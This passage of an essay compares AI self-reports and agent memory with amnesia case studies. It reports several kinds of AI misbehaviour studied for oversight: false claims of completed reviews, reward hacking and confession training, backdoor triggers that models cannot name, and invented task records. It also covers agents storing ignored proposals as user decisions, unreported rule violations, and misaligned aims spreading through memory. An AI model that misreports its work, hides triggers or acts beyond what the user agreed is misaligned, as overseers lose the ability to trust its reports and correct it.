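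Experiments that change the agent's situation could provide better evidence. The table lists the expected results for a false claim to have read every file.

| Change | Confabulation | Trained habit | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the agent a list of files it has not opened | It mostly drops the claim | It often repeats the claim | It repeats the claim if the user cannot see the list |
| Convince it that its grader rewards admissions | Little change | Little change without retraining | More admissions |
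| Ask for a separate account that cannot cost it anything | It repeats the claim | It may correct the claim | It often admits the truth |
| Give it further work that depends on the claim | It relies on the claim | It may do either | It opens the missing files first |

Smyth and colleagues ran none of these tests, so their results cannot separate the three causes. The last test is based on clinical observation of patients who show that they believe what they say by trying to leave the ward for work. No single result would be conclusive. For example, a liar might repeat the story in the separate account, and an agent that had sincerely overlooked some files might find them when it checked again.

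### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried training a model to give a separate account of its answers. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives its normal answer and then, on request, a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and whether it followed them. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer.

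In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it had not kept to the required lengths.

Barak, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that the method works because confessing is usually easier than lying well. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie might again succeed half the time, but a grader can easily verify an honest account of the cheating. If the honest account succeeds 90 percent of the time, its expected reward is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for lying.

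OpenAI tested this reasoning by training a model with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model's answers came to exploit this weakness, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases, including those in which it complied. If it had broken instructions in 22 percent of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed a fifth of its violations.

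Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. Confession training can therefore help a model admit that it knowingly cheated, but it is least useful for the errors most like confabulation. A model that wrongly believes a review is complete will probably repeat that claim in its confession.

Barak and colleagues suggest that a model's confession may be more accurate than an outside observer's report, because the model can draw on the internal activity behind its answer as well as the text. They have not yet tested this by comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. They also point out that a model may answer honestly about the failures it is asked about but leave out those it isn't asked about.

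Other training has reduced false reports in the answers themselves. On coding tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI says the coding-task rates do not reflect normal use.

A confession can be a confabulation. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers gave models hidden behaviours and then tried to get them to confess. A control model with no hidden behaviour also confessed. It described specific goals, mostly about maximising engagement and collecting data, and the details depended largely on the question. If an agent falsely confesses to skipping a file, someone can check its log, but no log records whether a model has a hidden goal.

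## Knowing one's own character without remembering events

A model's confession to a hidden goal describes its general character, as does its answer to a question such as "Do you tend to take risks?" Amnesia research gives some reason to trust such descriptions. A few patients who could not recall any events from all or part of their lives described their own personalities about as accurately as healthy people do.

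### Three patients who knew what they were like

K.C. had a motorcycle accident in 1981 that destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards he could not recall anything he had ever done. In a study published in 1993, the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him twice which traits on a list described him, and asked his mother which ones described her son. *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) reports that K.C.'s two sets of answers agreed 78 percent of the time and that his answers agreed with his mother's 73 percent of the time.

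These figures are less impressive than they look, because two people can agree often by chance. If K.C. and his mother had each picked 70 percent of the words at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the words.

The stronger evidence comes from a change in K.C.'s personality. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as a thrill-seeking extrovert before the accident and as friendly but reserved after it. He rated his own personality more than ten years later. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reports that his ratings matched his mother's view of his current personality, not her view of his earlier one. K.C. knew what he was now like, although he remembered none of the times he had behaved that way.

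*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., an 18-year-old student who lost her memories after hitting her head in a fall at the start of her second term at college. The loss was temporary, so the researchers could test her with and without her memories. Five days after the fall, they gave her 24 everyday words and asked her to recall an event from the past six months for each. She recalled none, while healthy students succeeded with 96 percent of the words. She also rated how well 80 traits described her at college, and did so again four weeks later, when her memories had returned.

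D.B. was a 78-year-old man whose heart had stopped while he was playing basketball. When Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides tested him about two months later, he could not recall any event from his life. He responded to only 6 of 24 cue words, and his family judged all six answers to be confabulations, pieced together from fragments of his distant past. He had also lost some general knowledge. For example, he said that British explorers had discovered America around 1812. He rated himself on 60 traits twice, a week apart.

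The table gives the correlations for W.J., D.B., and healthy people of similar age who did the same ratings. W.J.'s boyfriend and D.B.'s daughter supplied the outside ratings.

| Comparison | W.J. | Healthy students | D.B. | Healthy older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own ratings, first and second session | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Own ratings and those of someone close | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

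W.J. accepted 19 unflattering traits, such as "undependable", and D.B. accepted 14, so neither patient scored well just by claiming good qualities that a boyfriend or daughter would also grant them. D.B.'s self-ratings also matched his daughter's ratings of him much better than they matched the ratings that other people's children gave their parents (0.64 against an average of 0.30).

It is less clear that W.J. knew what she was like at college in particular. Her ratings of herself at high school, a period she partly remembered, correlated at 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college. Knowledge of her school years could therefore explain much of her success. The gap between 0.53 and 0.74 was statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

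### Stored summaries or a quick simulation?

Psychologists have proposed two main ways people judge their own traits. A woman who wonders whether she is generous may search her memory for generous acts and infer the answer from them. Or she may already have stored the conclusion "I am generous", which she can retain after forgetting the acts. K.C. and D.B. had no events to search, so their accurate ratings are evidence that people store such conclusions separately from episodic memory.

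Experiments with healthy people support the same view. If a woman decides whether she is generous by recalling generous acts, she should be quicker to recall one immediately afterwards. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* (Klein, 2013) reports that in over a dozen studies people were generally no quicker, except where the theory predicted that they would not yet have formed a summary of the trait.

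The summaries of one's own traits may also be separate from what one knows about other people. D.B.'s ratings of his daughter correlated only weakly with her ratings of herself (0.23, compared with 0.61 for healthy parents). Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides infer from this that the brain has a specialised store for knowledge of one's own traits.

Juskenaite and colleagues propose an explanation that needs no stored self-knowledge, which they call introspective computation. A patient asked whether he is independent imagines having a problem and notices whether he feels inclined to solve it himself or ask for help. This would explain why D.B. could judge himself but not his daughter, since he could not feel her inclinations. It would also explain why K.C. described his current personality. Juskenaite and colleagues concede that nobody has tested the idea directly in amnesic patients. A good test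 would be to question someone very soon after their personality changes, before they have had time to learn about it.

Both explanations could apply to a language model. Training might leave something like a summary in its weights, or the model might predict what it would do using the same weights that would produce the choice.

### Describing a former self

K.R., a 76-year-old former school counsellor with severe Alzheimer's disease, could not name a pencil. In *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*, Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) asked her to rate her own personality twice, two weeks apart. Her two sets of ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.86), but her ratings did not correlate significantly with those given by her daughter (0.31) or her carer (−0.11).

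The researchers then asked the daughter to rate K.R. as she had been before the illness. The correlation with K.R.'s self-ratings rose to 0.59, and it was 0.79 for the son-in-law's ratings of the same period. K.R. was describing her former personality accurately. She also knew her daughter's personality (0.65) but not her carer's (0.18), though she had known the carer for two and a half years. She could apparently no longer learn what anyone was like, including herself.

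Klein attributes the difference between K.C. and K.R. to semantic memory, which was largely intact in K.C. and badly damaged in K.R. D.B.'s case provides little evidence about this, because his old and current personalities may have been much the same two months after his heart attack.

A similar patient, R, has had severe amnesia since a brain infection in 1980. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports that his self-ratings a year apart were slightly more consistent than those of healthy people (0.75 against 0.71). He rated himself as introverted, while his mother and sister rated him as more outgoing. His family said his self-description better fit the reserved man they had known before the infection.

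R had also lost his sense of smell but did not know it. When he was blindfolded, he could not smell a lemon, but once he could see it, he said he could smell it. When asked about the difference, he replied, "I guess sight makes things easier."

People can have an outdated view of themselves without having amnesia. *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* found that patients with two forms of dementia that affect the frontal and temporal lobes rated their own empathy, on average, within a quarter of a point of how relatives rated their pre-illness empathy, though individual patients varied widely. Juskenaite and colleagues note that people with frontotemporal dementia often have fairly good memories at first but are unaware of dramatic changes in their personalities. The researchers suspect that K.R. also failed to understand how other people would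 see her behaviour.

### How far to trust the cases

The evidence comes from a handful of patients, and researchers are more likely to write up a patient who shows something surprising. Less favourable cases include S.G., described in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023). He lost memories of his past after his brain was short of oxygen, and he was less certain of his own traits than other people were of theirs.

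Relatives are an imperfect standard too. Tolea and Galvin (2020), in *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, compared the ratings of 79 patients, most of them with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, with those of their caregivers. Agreement was only moderate, for example 0.43 for openness and 0.49 for agreeableness, where 1 is perfect. They also point out that relatives asked about a patient's lifelong traits often describe the person before the illness. Such a description can make a patient's outdated self-description look accurate.

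Researchers can avoid this problem with a model, because they can give it the same choice hundreds of times and count what it does.

### Models that can name a trained habit

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models on examples of a particular habit. In one set of examples, the model chose the riskier economic option, but the examples never described this as risk-taking. When the researchers then asked the model about itself, without showing it any examples, it described itself as inclined to take risks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes another case, in which a model trained to write unsafe programs stated, "The code I write is insecure."

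This is the closest parallel to K.C. The model's context contained none of the choices it had been trained on, but training had left something in its weights that let it state the pattern.

The change inside a model that produces accurate self-descriptions can be very simple. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced them by fine-tuning models with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of a common add-on that adjusts a network without retraining all of it. They also reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding a single fixed pattern to the network's activity, much as in concept injection.

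A less impressive explanation would be that fine-tuning adds something like "risk" to the network's activity whatever the subject. This could affect both the model's choices and the words it uses in descriptions. D.B.'s ratings of his daughter suggest a way to check. A researcher could ask the risk-trained model to describe another model, or a typical investor. If it called them bold as well, its description of itself would be poor evidence of self-knowledge. An overseer might still find the description useful if it changed when the model's risk-taking did.

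Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the ability is specific to particular subjects, with separate internal representations for different tasks. A model that correctly reports its taste for risk may therefore fail to report another habit. Habits that appear only under certain conditions are even harder to report. Betley and colleagues trained some models to behave differently when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models could sometimes report that they had such a habit, but they could not normally name the trigger, which is what an overseer would most need to know.

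### Predicting one's own behaviour

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that an observer could not learn from its behaviour. They trained one model to predict how it would respond to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first model's responses from records of its behaviour. The first model still predicted its own responses better than the second did. Morris and colleagues had found a similar advantage in people reporting what had mattered to them in choosing a home.

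When Binder's group changed a model's behaviour by further training, the model's predictions of its own behaviour shifted towards the new behaviour. K.C. likewise kept up with changes in his personality, but K.R. did not. The method worked only for simple tasks, however.

In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested whether language models have special access to their own linguistic preferences. They measured each model's preferences by comparing the probabilities it gave to two sentences, and also asked it directly, for example, which sentence was grammatical. If a model has special access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage.

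The models in this study often answered correctly, but any two well-trained models have learned much the same grammar, so correct answers about grammar are little evidence of self-knowledge. The result is compatible with Binder's, because his models were trained to predict their own behaviour and Song's were not. It suggests that users should not assume self-knowledge in a model without that training.

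*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) connects this research with the experiments on momentary internal states. It cites work in which a model could sometimes describe a trained habit even though fine-tuning had added only a fixed vector to its activity. Based on this result, the paper suggests that knowledge of habits and detection of injected concepts may share some mechanisms.

### Text about AI and a taught character

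A model can also describe itself by repeating what it has read. Its training data include news reports, fiction and forum posts about AI. Few people outside the company write about a model before its release, so most of this text is about older models. A new model that draws on this text may list limitations that only older models had.

Developers also deliberately teach a model a character. They may train it on examples in which it is curious and honest, or on documents that describe it that way, and they can add a description to its standing instructions. They usually want to change both how the model behaves and how it describes itself, but one can change more than the other. For example, a model may learn to describe itself as cautious without becoming as cautious as it says.

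K.C. may have learned about himself partly in this way. If his semantic memory could absorb new facts, he could have learned that he was quiet from people repeatedly telling him so. His self-ratings would then have been accurate because they repeated his family's accurate description of him.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

*When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test case. The researchers cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and asked them questions that therapists use with people. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, reported that the models told stories of punishment and shame. They described their first stage of training as a chaotic childhood, reinforcement learning as punishment and safety testing as betrayal. Anthropic's Claude repeatedly declined the role and said it had no feelings.

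The researchers did not suggest a story of trauma, but they assured the models that they could "fully trust me as your therapist" and asked follow-up questions when a model mentioned its developers or testing.

For the July 2026 update of the paper, the researchers tested how stable the stories were over 525 sessions. Removing the earlier conversation changed the frequency of the main themes by 0.13 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41), which is compatible with no change. Contradicting the story did not detectably reduce it. Restricting the models' vocabulary cut explicit training terms by 93 percent, but the models expressed related ideas in other words. The same themes appeared when the researchers replaced therapy with a performance review.

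The themes must therefore come mostly from the weights or from standing instructions, rather than from what the models had said a few turns earlier. But K.R.'s very consistent ratings show that a stable self-description can still be wrong about the present.

The basic facts in the stories are roughly true, since developers do train these models with rewards and penalties and do try to provoke them into misbehaving. A model could have learned this from published accounts of AI development, and the shame in the stories could come from human accounts of therapy. Khadangi and colleagues accept that imitation can explain why a model sounds distressed, but say it doesn't explain why particular models keep returning to the same themes, or why these themes differ between model families. Differences in training text and in the character each company teaches could also produce that pattern.

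The models' anxiety scores were much less stable than the themes. The researchers used the GAD-7, a seven-question questionnaire scored out of 21, on which 10 or more indicates at least moderate anxiety in a person. Scores reached that level in 80 percent of sessions with a warm therapist, in 96 percent with one who used a cognitive therapy style, and in none with a neutral therapist or one who kept firm boundaries.

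The layout of the questionnaire also mattered, as these scores from the study's main set of questionnaires show.

| Model version | One question at a time | All questions at once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
| Grok, 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT and Grok often recognised a questionnaire when they saw all its questions at once, and then gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. A score that falls from 12 to 0 when the questions appear together is not a usable measure of a stable trait, although people also hide or exaggerate their anxiety depending on who is asking.

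Khadangi and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in the models' output and do not claim that the models suffer. The pattern could matter to a vulnerable user who turns to a chatbot for support and is told that the chatbot feels ashamed.

The stories would count as self-knowledge only if they predicted what the models do elsewhere. For example, a model that says it is always on guard against mistakes should check its work more often than a model that doesn't say this. Claude's denial that it has feelings needs the same scrutiny, because Claude would say this if it were true, but also if its developer had taught it to say so.

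### Current habit, taught text or earlier version

Suppose a programming agent says, "I always ask before deleting files." To find out where this description comes from, a developer could train a copy of the agent on examples in which it deletes files without asking, with no text that comments on the habit. If the copy stops claiming that it asks, its description follows its behaviour, as in the experiments by Betley and colleagues.

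Researchers could train another copy of the model only on documents stating that the agent deletes files freely. If the copy then says it deletes files freely but still asks before deleting them, it is repeating what it read. The documents might also change its behaviour, which would make the result harder to interpret.

The description may also have been true of an earlier version. Developers often build a new version by training an old one further, or by training on text the old one wrote, and the new training may change a habit but leave the description unchanged. If the developer still has the earlier version, they can give both versions the same 100 cluttered folders. Suppose the old version asks before deleting in 95 cases and the new one in 40. The claim "I always ask" then fits the old version much better, just as K.R.'s ratings fitted her personality before the illness. The developer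 can test the earlier version directly, while K.R.'s daughter had to rely on her memory of what her mother used to be like.

After such a count, the developer no longer needs the agent's opinion about this habit. Self-descriptions would be most useful for habits nobody has thought to test, but evidence that models can report one trained habit does not show that they can report untested ones.

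## What persistent memory changes for the oversight of agents

Persistent memory can help an agent report what it did yesterday, but the agent can still be wrong, just as an amnesic patient with a diary can be wrong about his past. The accuracy of its reports depends largely on who wrote the stored material, who can change it, and whether the agent uses it correctly.

### Five kinds of record

Developers use "memory" for different kinds of records, some of which can support a self-report much better than others. The table also includes summaries of long sessions, which are persistent memory only if the software keeps them for later sessions.

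| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | False self-reports it could prevent | False self-reports it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls and results | The surrounding software | The operator, and the agent if it can edit the log files | "I ran the tests" when no test ran | Wrong reasons, and wrong conclusions from true results |
| Summary of a long session | Usually the model | The model, each time it summarises again | Wrong accounts of the session's main results | Any that depend on a detail the summary left out |
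| The agent's own notes | The model | The agent, and often the user | "We have never worked on this before" | Any that repeat a mistake in the notes |
| Retrieved past conversations | The user and the model, in the original exchange | The operator, and sometimes the user | Wrong accounts of what either side said | Claims that were already false, and errors about passages the search missed |
| Changes to the weights | The developer, through training | The developer, through more training | Wrong descriptions of the model's general habits | Wrong accounts of particular sessions |

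The log is the best evidence of an agent's actions, unless the agent has permission to edit it. An agent may still fail to consult even a perfect log, as the many false claims of complete reviews showed.

A model's weights are a poor place to store a record of events. Kalai and his colleagues' result about birthdays implies that a model will often be wrong about arbitrary facts that appear only once in its training text, and most details of a session are facts of that kind. An overseer also can't read a particular memory in the weights, as they can in a written note.

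Saved conversations record what each side said word for word, but the software has to find the right passage. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) simulated 50 people over 15 days and asked their assistants questions such as who had first mentioned an appointment, and when. Some questions were about things nobody had said, and the assistant should have declined to answer those. With one small model, switching memory systems raised accuracy on the content of conversations by more than 20 percentage points, while using a larger model with the same memory system raised it by less than 5. A false account of an old conversation may therefore result from a bad search, which a better model would not fix.

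### Summaries that lose the rules

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what summaries of long sessions leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: they could not copy the original, use the internet, or base their version on the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

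In a study of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that the user typed may exist only in the conversation.

If an agent's summary omits the user's rule against using the internet, the agent may use the internet and still sincerely report that it followed every instruction. In this case, the missing information causes the false report. An overseer can detect the error by comparing the log with the user's original message, but the agent can't detect it from the summary alone.

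*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this kind of deletion from a model's tendency to overlook instructions that are still present in a long context. Reminding the agent to follow its instructions may help if it has overlooked one, but not if the summary has removed it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests a more direct solution, storing the user's standing instructions separately from the summary.

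Summaries can also preserve a false account. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes an agent that had to check 64 files in 16 phases while the software summarised its session 138 times. The agent skipped two phases and invented a new numbering scheme, including a "Phase 52" that covered files 203 to 206. It then searched its old transcripts for a specification that had never existed. Each new summary passed the invented scheme on to the next part of the session.

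### Wrong lessons in "Honest Lying"

An agent's notes about its own failures carry a particular risk, because the model that made the mistake also explains it. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a note about what went wrong after each failed attempt at a task and reads its notes before trying again. The study analysed records of agents doing simulated household chores by typing commands.

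Of 134 chores, 50 required at least one note, and in 16 of these the agent largely stopped writing anything new. None of the 121 notes from those 16 chores named the right object. For one of these chores, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the software restated the correct task before every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues measure this repetition with the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR):

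RRR = *c* ÷ (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of notes, and *c* is the number that are near copies of an earlier note. A note is a near copy if its text scores at least 0.85 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The formula subtracts 1 from *n* because the first note has no earlier note to copy.

Suppose an agent writes these five notes about the mug:

| Note | Content | Near copy of an earlier note? |
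|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heat the tomato before moving it | – |
| 2 | The same sentence with one word changed | Yes |
| 3 | Search the cupboards first | No |
| 4 | Note 1 again | Yes |
| 5 | Note 3 again | Yes |

Three of the four later notes are near copies, so the RRR is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The researchers call an agent's memory "frozen" at 0.5 or above. The RRR measures repetition, not falsehood, so five different false notes would score 0, and an agent that kept repeating a correct note would score 1.

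To improve the notes, the researchers wrote a program that searched the record of each attempt for repeated commands and commands that had no effect. The program added these failures to the prompt for the next note. The agent then named the right object in 134 of 156 notes, or 86 percent, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task and told the agent to name the exact objects, which may account for much of the improvement.

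Better notes did little to improve the agent's success. It solved 3 of the 16 chores with the program's help and 2 with no notes. Those two are the only chores in which the researchers showed that memory did harm. The agent solved both on the first attempt without notes but needed 7 and 8 attempts with them. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts even without notes, so the notes cannot have been the only obstacle. The paper's figures for the original runs also conflict, since it counts none of the 16 chores as solved but lists how many attempts each took to solve.

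The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. GPT-4o mini, a somewhat newer model, named the right object in all 142 of its notes but still completed only two chores. The tomato error may therefore be weak evidence about today's agents.

The case still shows that an agent can act on a false belief about its situation, as Schnider's retired psychiatrist did, even when the truth is in its context.

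### Do newer agents do better?

Newer agents can also perform worse when they store their own lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested three recent open models on household chores, online shopping and simple science experiments. Each agent practised for ten rounds and then attempted tasks it had not practised. The table gives the average success rate across the nine combinations of model and task type.

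| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Records of its attempts and their outcomes | 53.5% |
| Only the lessons it had drawn from them | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, with new lessons for each task that it then discarded | 59.9% |

The last method also learned when to write a lesson, so discarding lessons does not explain its whole advantage. But when versions of this method differed only in whether they stored or discarded their lessons, discarding was better in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

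An agent may relearn a faulty lesson after someone deletes it, because the records of what the agent did while following the lesson remain. Suppose an agent concludes that mugs are always in the cupboard and searches only there. After the lesson is deleted, the records still show an agent that looked for mugs in cupboards and sometimes found them, and a model that reads these records may well draw the same conclusion again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found associations between earlier and later faulty lessons that fit this explanation, but the associations do not prove that the earlier lessons caused the later ones.

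Rewriting a model's memory does not reliably remove mistakes. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a bias in which a claim that is already wrong survives repeated updates to the memory.

### What assistants store about their users

ChatGPT's memories are mostly about its users, but they also affect what it says about its own past. If it tells someone "You said you like Nirvana", it is making a claim about an earlier conversation.

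*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from donated ChatGPT histories. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without a request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently.

The researchers also report that 84 percent of the material was grounded in what users had said. They measured how much of an entry's wording appeared in the user's whole history, including memories ChatGPT had already saved. When they compared entries only with the message that had triggered them, the overlap fell to 47 percent. Shared wording is also weak evidence of truth, because "User likes Nirvana" and "User hates Nirvana" would score almost the same.

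In a more useful check, another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 percent of the entries as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Some ratings may be too low because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded.

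Most of ChatGPT's entries therefore seem faithful, but 4 percent of 2,050 is still about 80 entries. Each could lead the model to give a false account of an earlier conversation, with a stored record to support it.

An agent can also record its own idea as the user's decision. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of conversation histories. In one example, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts the offer in one history and ignores it in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

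The researchers tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two different models. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86 to 100 percent of cases. An agent that later says "You told me to decline these" would be accurately reporting what is in its memory, even though the user never said it. This resembles Dora's mistake about the rats, except that here the mistake is already in the stored record.

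Access to the complete conversations did not solve the problem. The four models tested with full histories handled both members of a pair correctly only 3 to 14 percent of the time. In most of the errors, the model had access to the evidence that the user had not agreed. These were small, cheap models, and larger ones might do better.

### Clive Wearing's diary

A record helps its owner only if he recognises and believes it. Clive Wearing, an English musician, developed a brain infection in March 1985 that left him with a memory span of seconds. In Radiolab's *Clive* (2010), his wife Deborah recalls putting a diary by his hospital bed. His family first used it to note down where he was, then encouraged him to write in it himself.

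Wearing filled the diary with announcements that he had just woken up. In *The Abyss*, Sacks (2007) quotes entries from 2:10, 2:14 and 2:35 one afternoon, in which Wearing wrote that he was "properly", "finally" and then "completely" awake. He often crossed out an entry before writing the next. According to an interview with Deborah published by Macmillan, he would look at the previous entry and say, "That wasn't me."

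Wearing recognised his own handwriting. In a recording that Radiolab broadcast, Deborah asks him whether a diary entry is in his hand, and he replies, "Yes it is, but I know nothing about it at all." Sacks points out that other amnesic patients can infer from their handwriting that they must have been doing something they can't remember. Wearing had the same evidence but always concluded that he had only just become conscious.

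Each entry correctly recorded that he was awake at a certain time, but falsely claimed that he was awake for the first time. He later denied having been awake when he wrote the old entries, and repeated the false claim in new ones. Anyone else who read the diary could see that he had been awake all afternoon, so it was a much better record for his wife and doctors than for him.

The experiments on recognising inserted text showed that some models also disown their own work. The agents in "Honest Lying" made the opposite mistake, trusting their notes about the tomato over the correct instructions in front of them. An agent needs to be able to reject a note that conflicts with better evidence, but Wearing's case shows what can happen when someone does the reverse.

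### What overseers gain

A lasting record lets an overseer compare an agent's accounts over time. Suppose an agent reports on Monday that it has moved all of a company's customer records to a new database, and on Thursday that a third of them still need moving. Unless something changed in between, one of the reports is false, and the overseer can check the log to see which. The overseer can make this comparison even if the agent remembers neither report.

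Stored commitments also give overseers something definite to check. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a system that compares a programming agent's work with its saved rules after each turn. In its main example, the agent breaks a developer's saved rule about handling payments when it charges a test order. A review run in a separate copy of the conversation finds the violation, which the agent has not mentioned.

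*MemoSync* labels such findings "audit-found" and those based on the agent's own account "self-reported". Ben can use the labels to see which findings he can trust without relying on the agent's honesty or self-knowledge. He can also make the rule compulsory for the next turn. The check still depends on a language model's reading of the transcript, so it is less certain than a simple program that looks for a forbidden command.

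Overseers can trace causes across sessions. If an agent deletes a file on Wednesday, the reason may be a note it wrote on Monday. An investigator can check this by running the same request repeatedly with and without Monday's note. For this test, the software must have logged which stored items it gave the agent, because the agent may not be able to identify which of them influenced it.

*LEDGER* (2026) tests whether memory systems for coding agents make this kind of investigation possible. It examines both the stored evidence a model receives and the model's answer, and classifies faulty evidence as out of date, contradictory, from an untrusted source or already deleted by the user. An overseer can then tell whether the model misread good evidence or accurately reported bad evidence.

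### What memory costs them

The most direct problem with persistent memory is that an agent's early mistake can become later evidence. Suppose an agent deletes a settings file on Monday and notes that it was a duplicate, without having compared the two files. On Tuesday it reads the note and adds that old settings files in this project are redundant. On Wednesday it deletes another one and cites both notes. The overseer sees two pieces of evidence, but both depend on a comparison the agent never made.

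The problem grows when several agents share a memory. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) warns that agents may repeat a claim because they copied it from one another or had the same prompt. Software that treats this repetition as confirmation can turn one error into a lasting "fact".

Memory also makes behaviour harder to reproduce. Suppose an agent deleted a file and an investigator wants to know why. If the agent is stateless, the investigator needs the same model, settings, context and tools, and can then repeat the request many times. If it has persistent memory, they also need the memory store exactly as it was when the agent acted. If the software has since revised a note, the agent may behave differently, and nobody may be able to find out why it deleted the file.

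Safety tests have the same weakness if developers run them only with an empty memory. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Hermes and OpenJarvis, turning memory on made the agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out proposals that users had ignored. A test without memory would have missed that increase. Developers can test an agent with several memory stores, but they cannot anticipate everything it will have saved after six months of use.

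Persistent memory can carry aims as well as facts from one session to the next. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one agent an unwanted aim and found that the aim could influence later sessions through the agent's own notes. Outsiders may also tamper with stored memory, which Das and colleagues identify as the main concern of earlier research.

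Persistent memory also accumulates private data. Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28 percent of ChatGPT's memory entries and especially sensitive data, most often about health, in 7 percent. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied more than a thousand users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and reported that ChatGPT's memory could turn a passing symptom into what looked like a permanent diagnosis. Such an entry is both a privacy risk and a false record of what the user said.

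Assistants may reveal what they have stored to the wrong person, and an assistant can seem discreet only because it searches its memory poorly. In Zhang and Ma's tests, models often disclosed protected facts when the researchers gave them exactly the right conversations. When the models relied on memory systems to search for those conversations, they mostly failed to find the protected facts.

A complete log has the same problem, since it may contain even more private information than the agent's notes. Operators have to decide who may read it and how long to keep it. If they delete a log to protect a user's privacy, they also lose the evidence they need to check what the agent did for that user.

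### Should agents have memory at all?

The argument for keeping agents memoryless is that every session starts from a known state. Wrong conclusions don't carry over to later sessions, developers can repeat their tests, and one user's medical history can't appear in a later conversation with someone else. The agent can truthfully say that it doesn't remember yesterday, and an overseer reading the log doesn't have to work out how old notes influenced its answer.

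But a memoryless agent has to keep rediscovering the same facts, or its user has to keep repeating them. *LEDGER* gives two examples: which database a service uses and who is on call. The user may also forget to repeat a safety rule. An agent that works on a shared project is rarely memoryless in practice, since it leaves code, comments and documents that its later sessions will read. Removing the official memory feature may only make the remaining memory harder to find.

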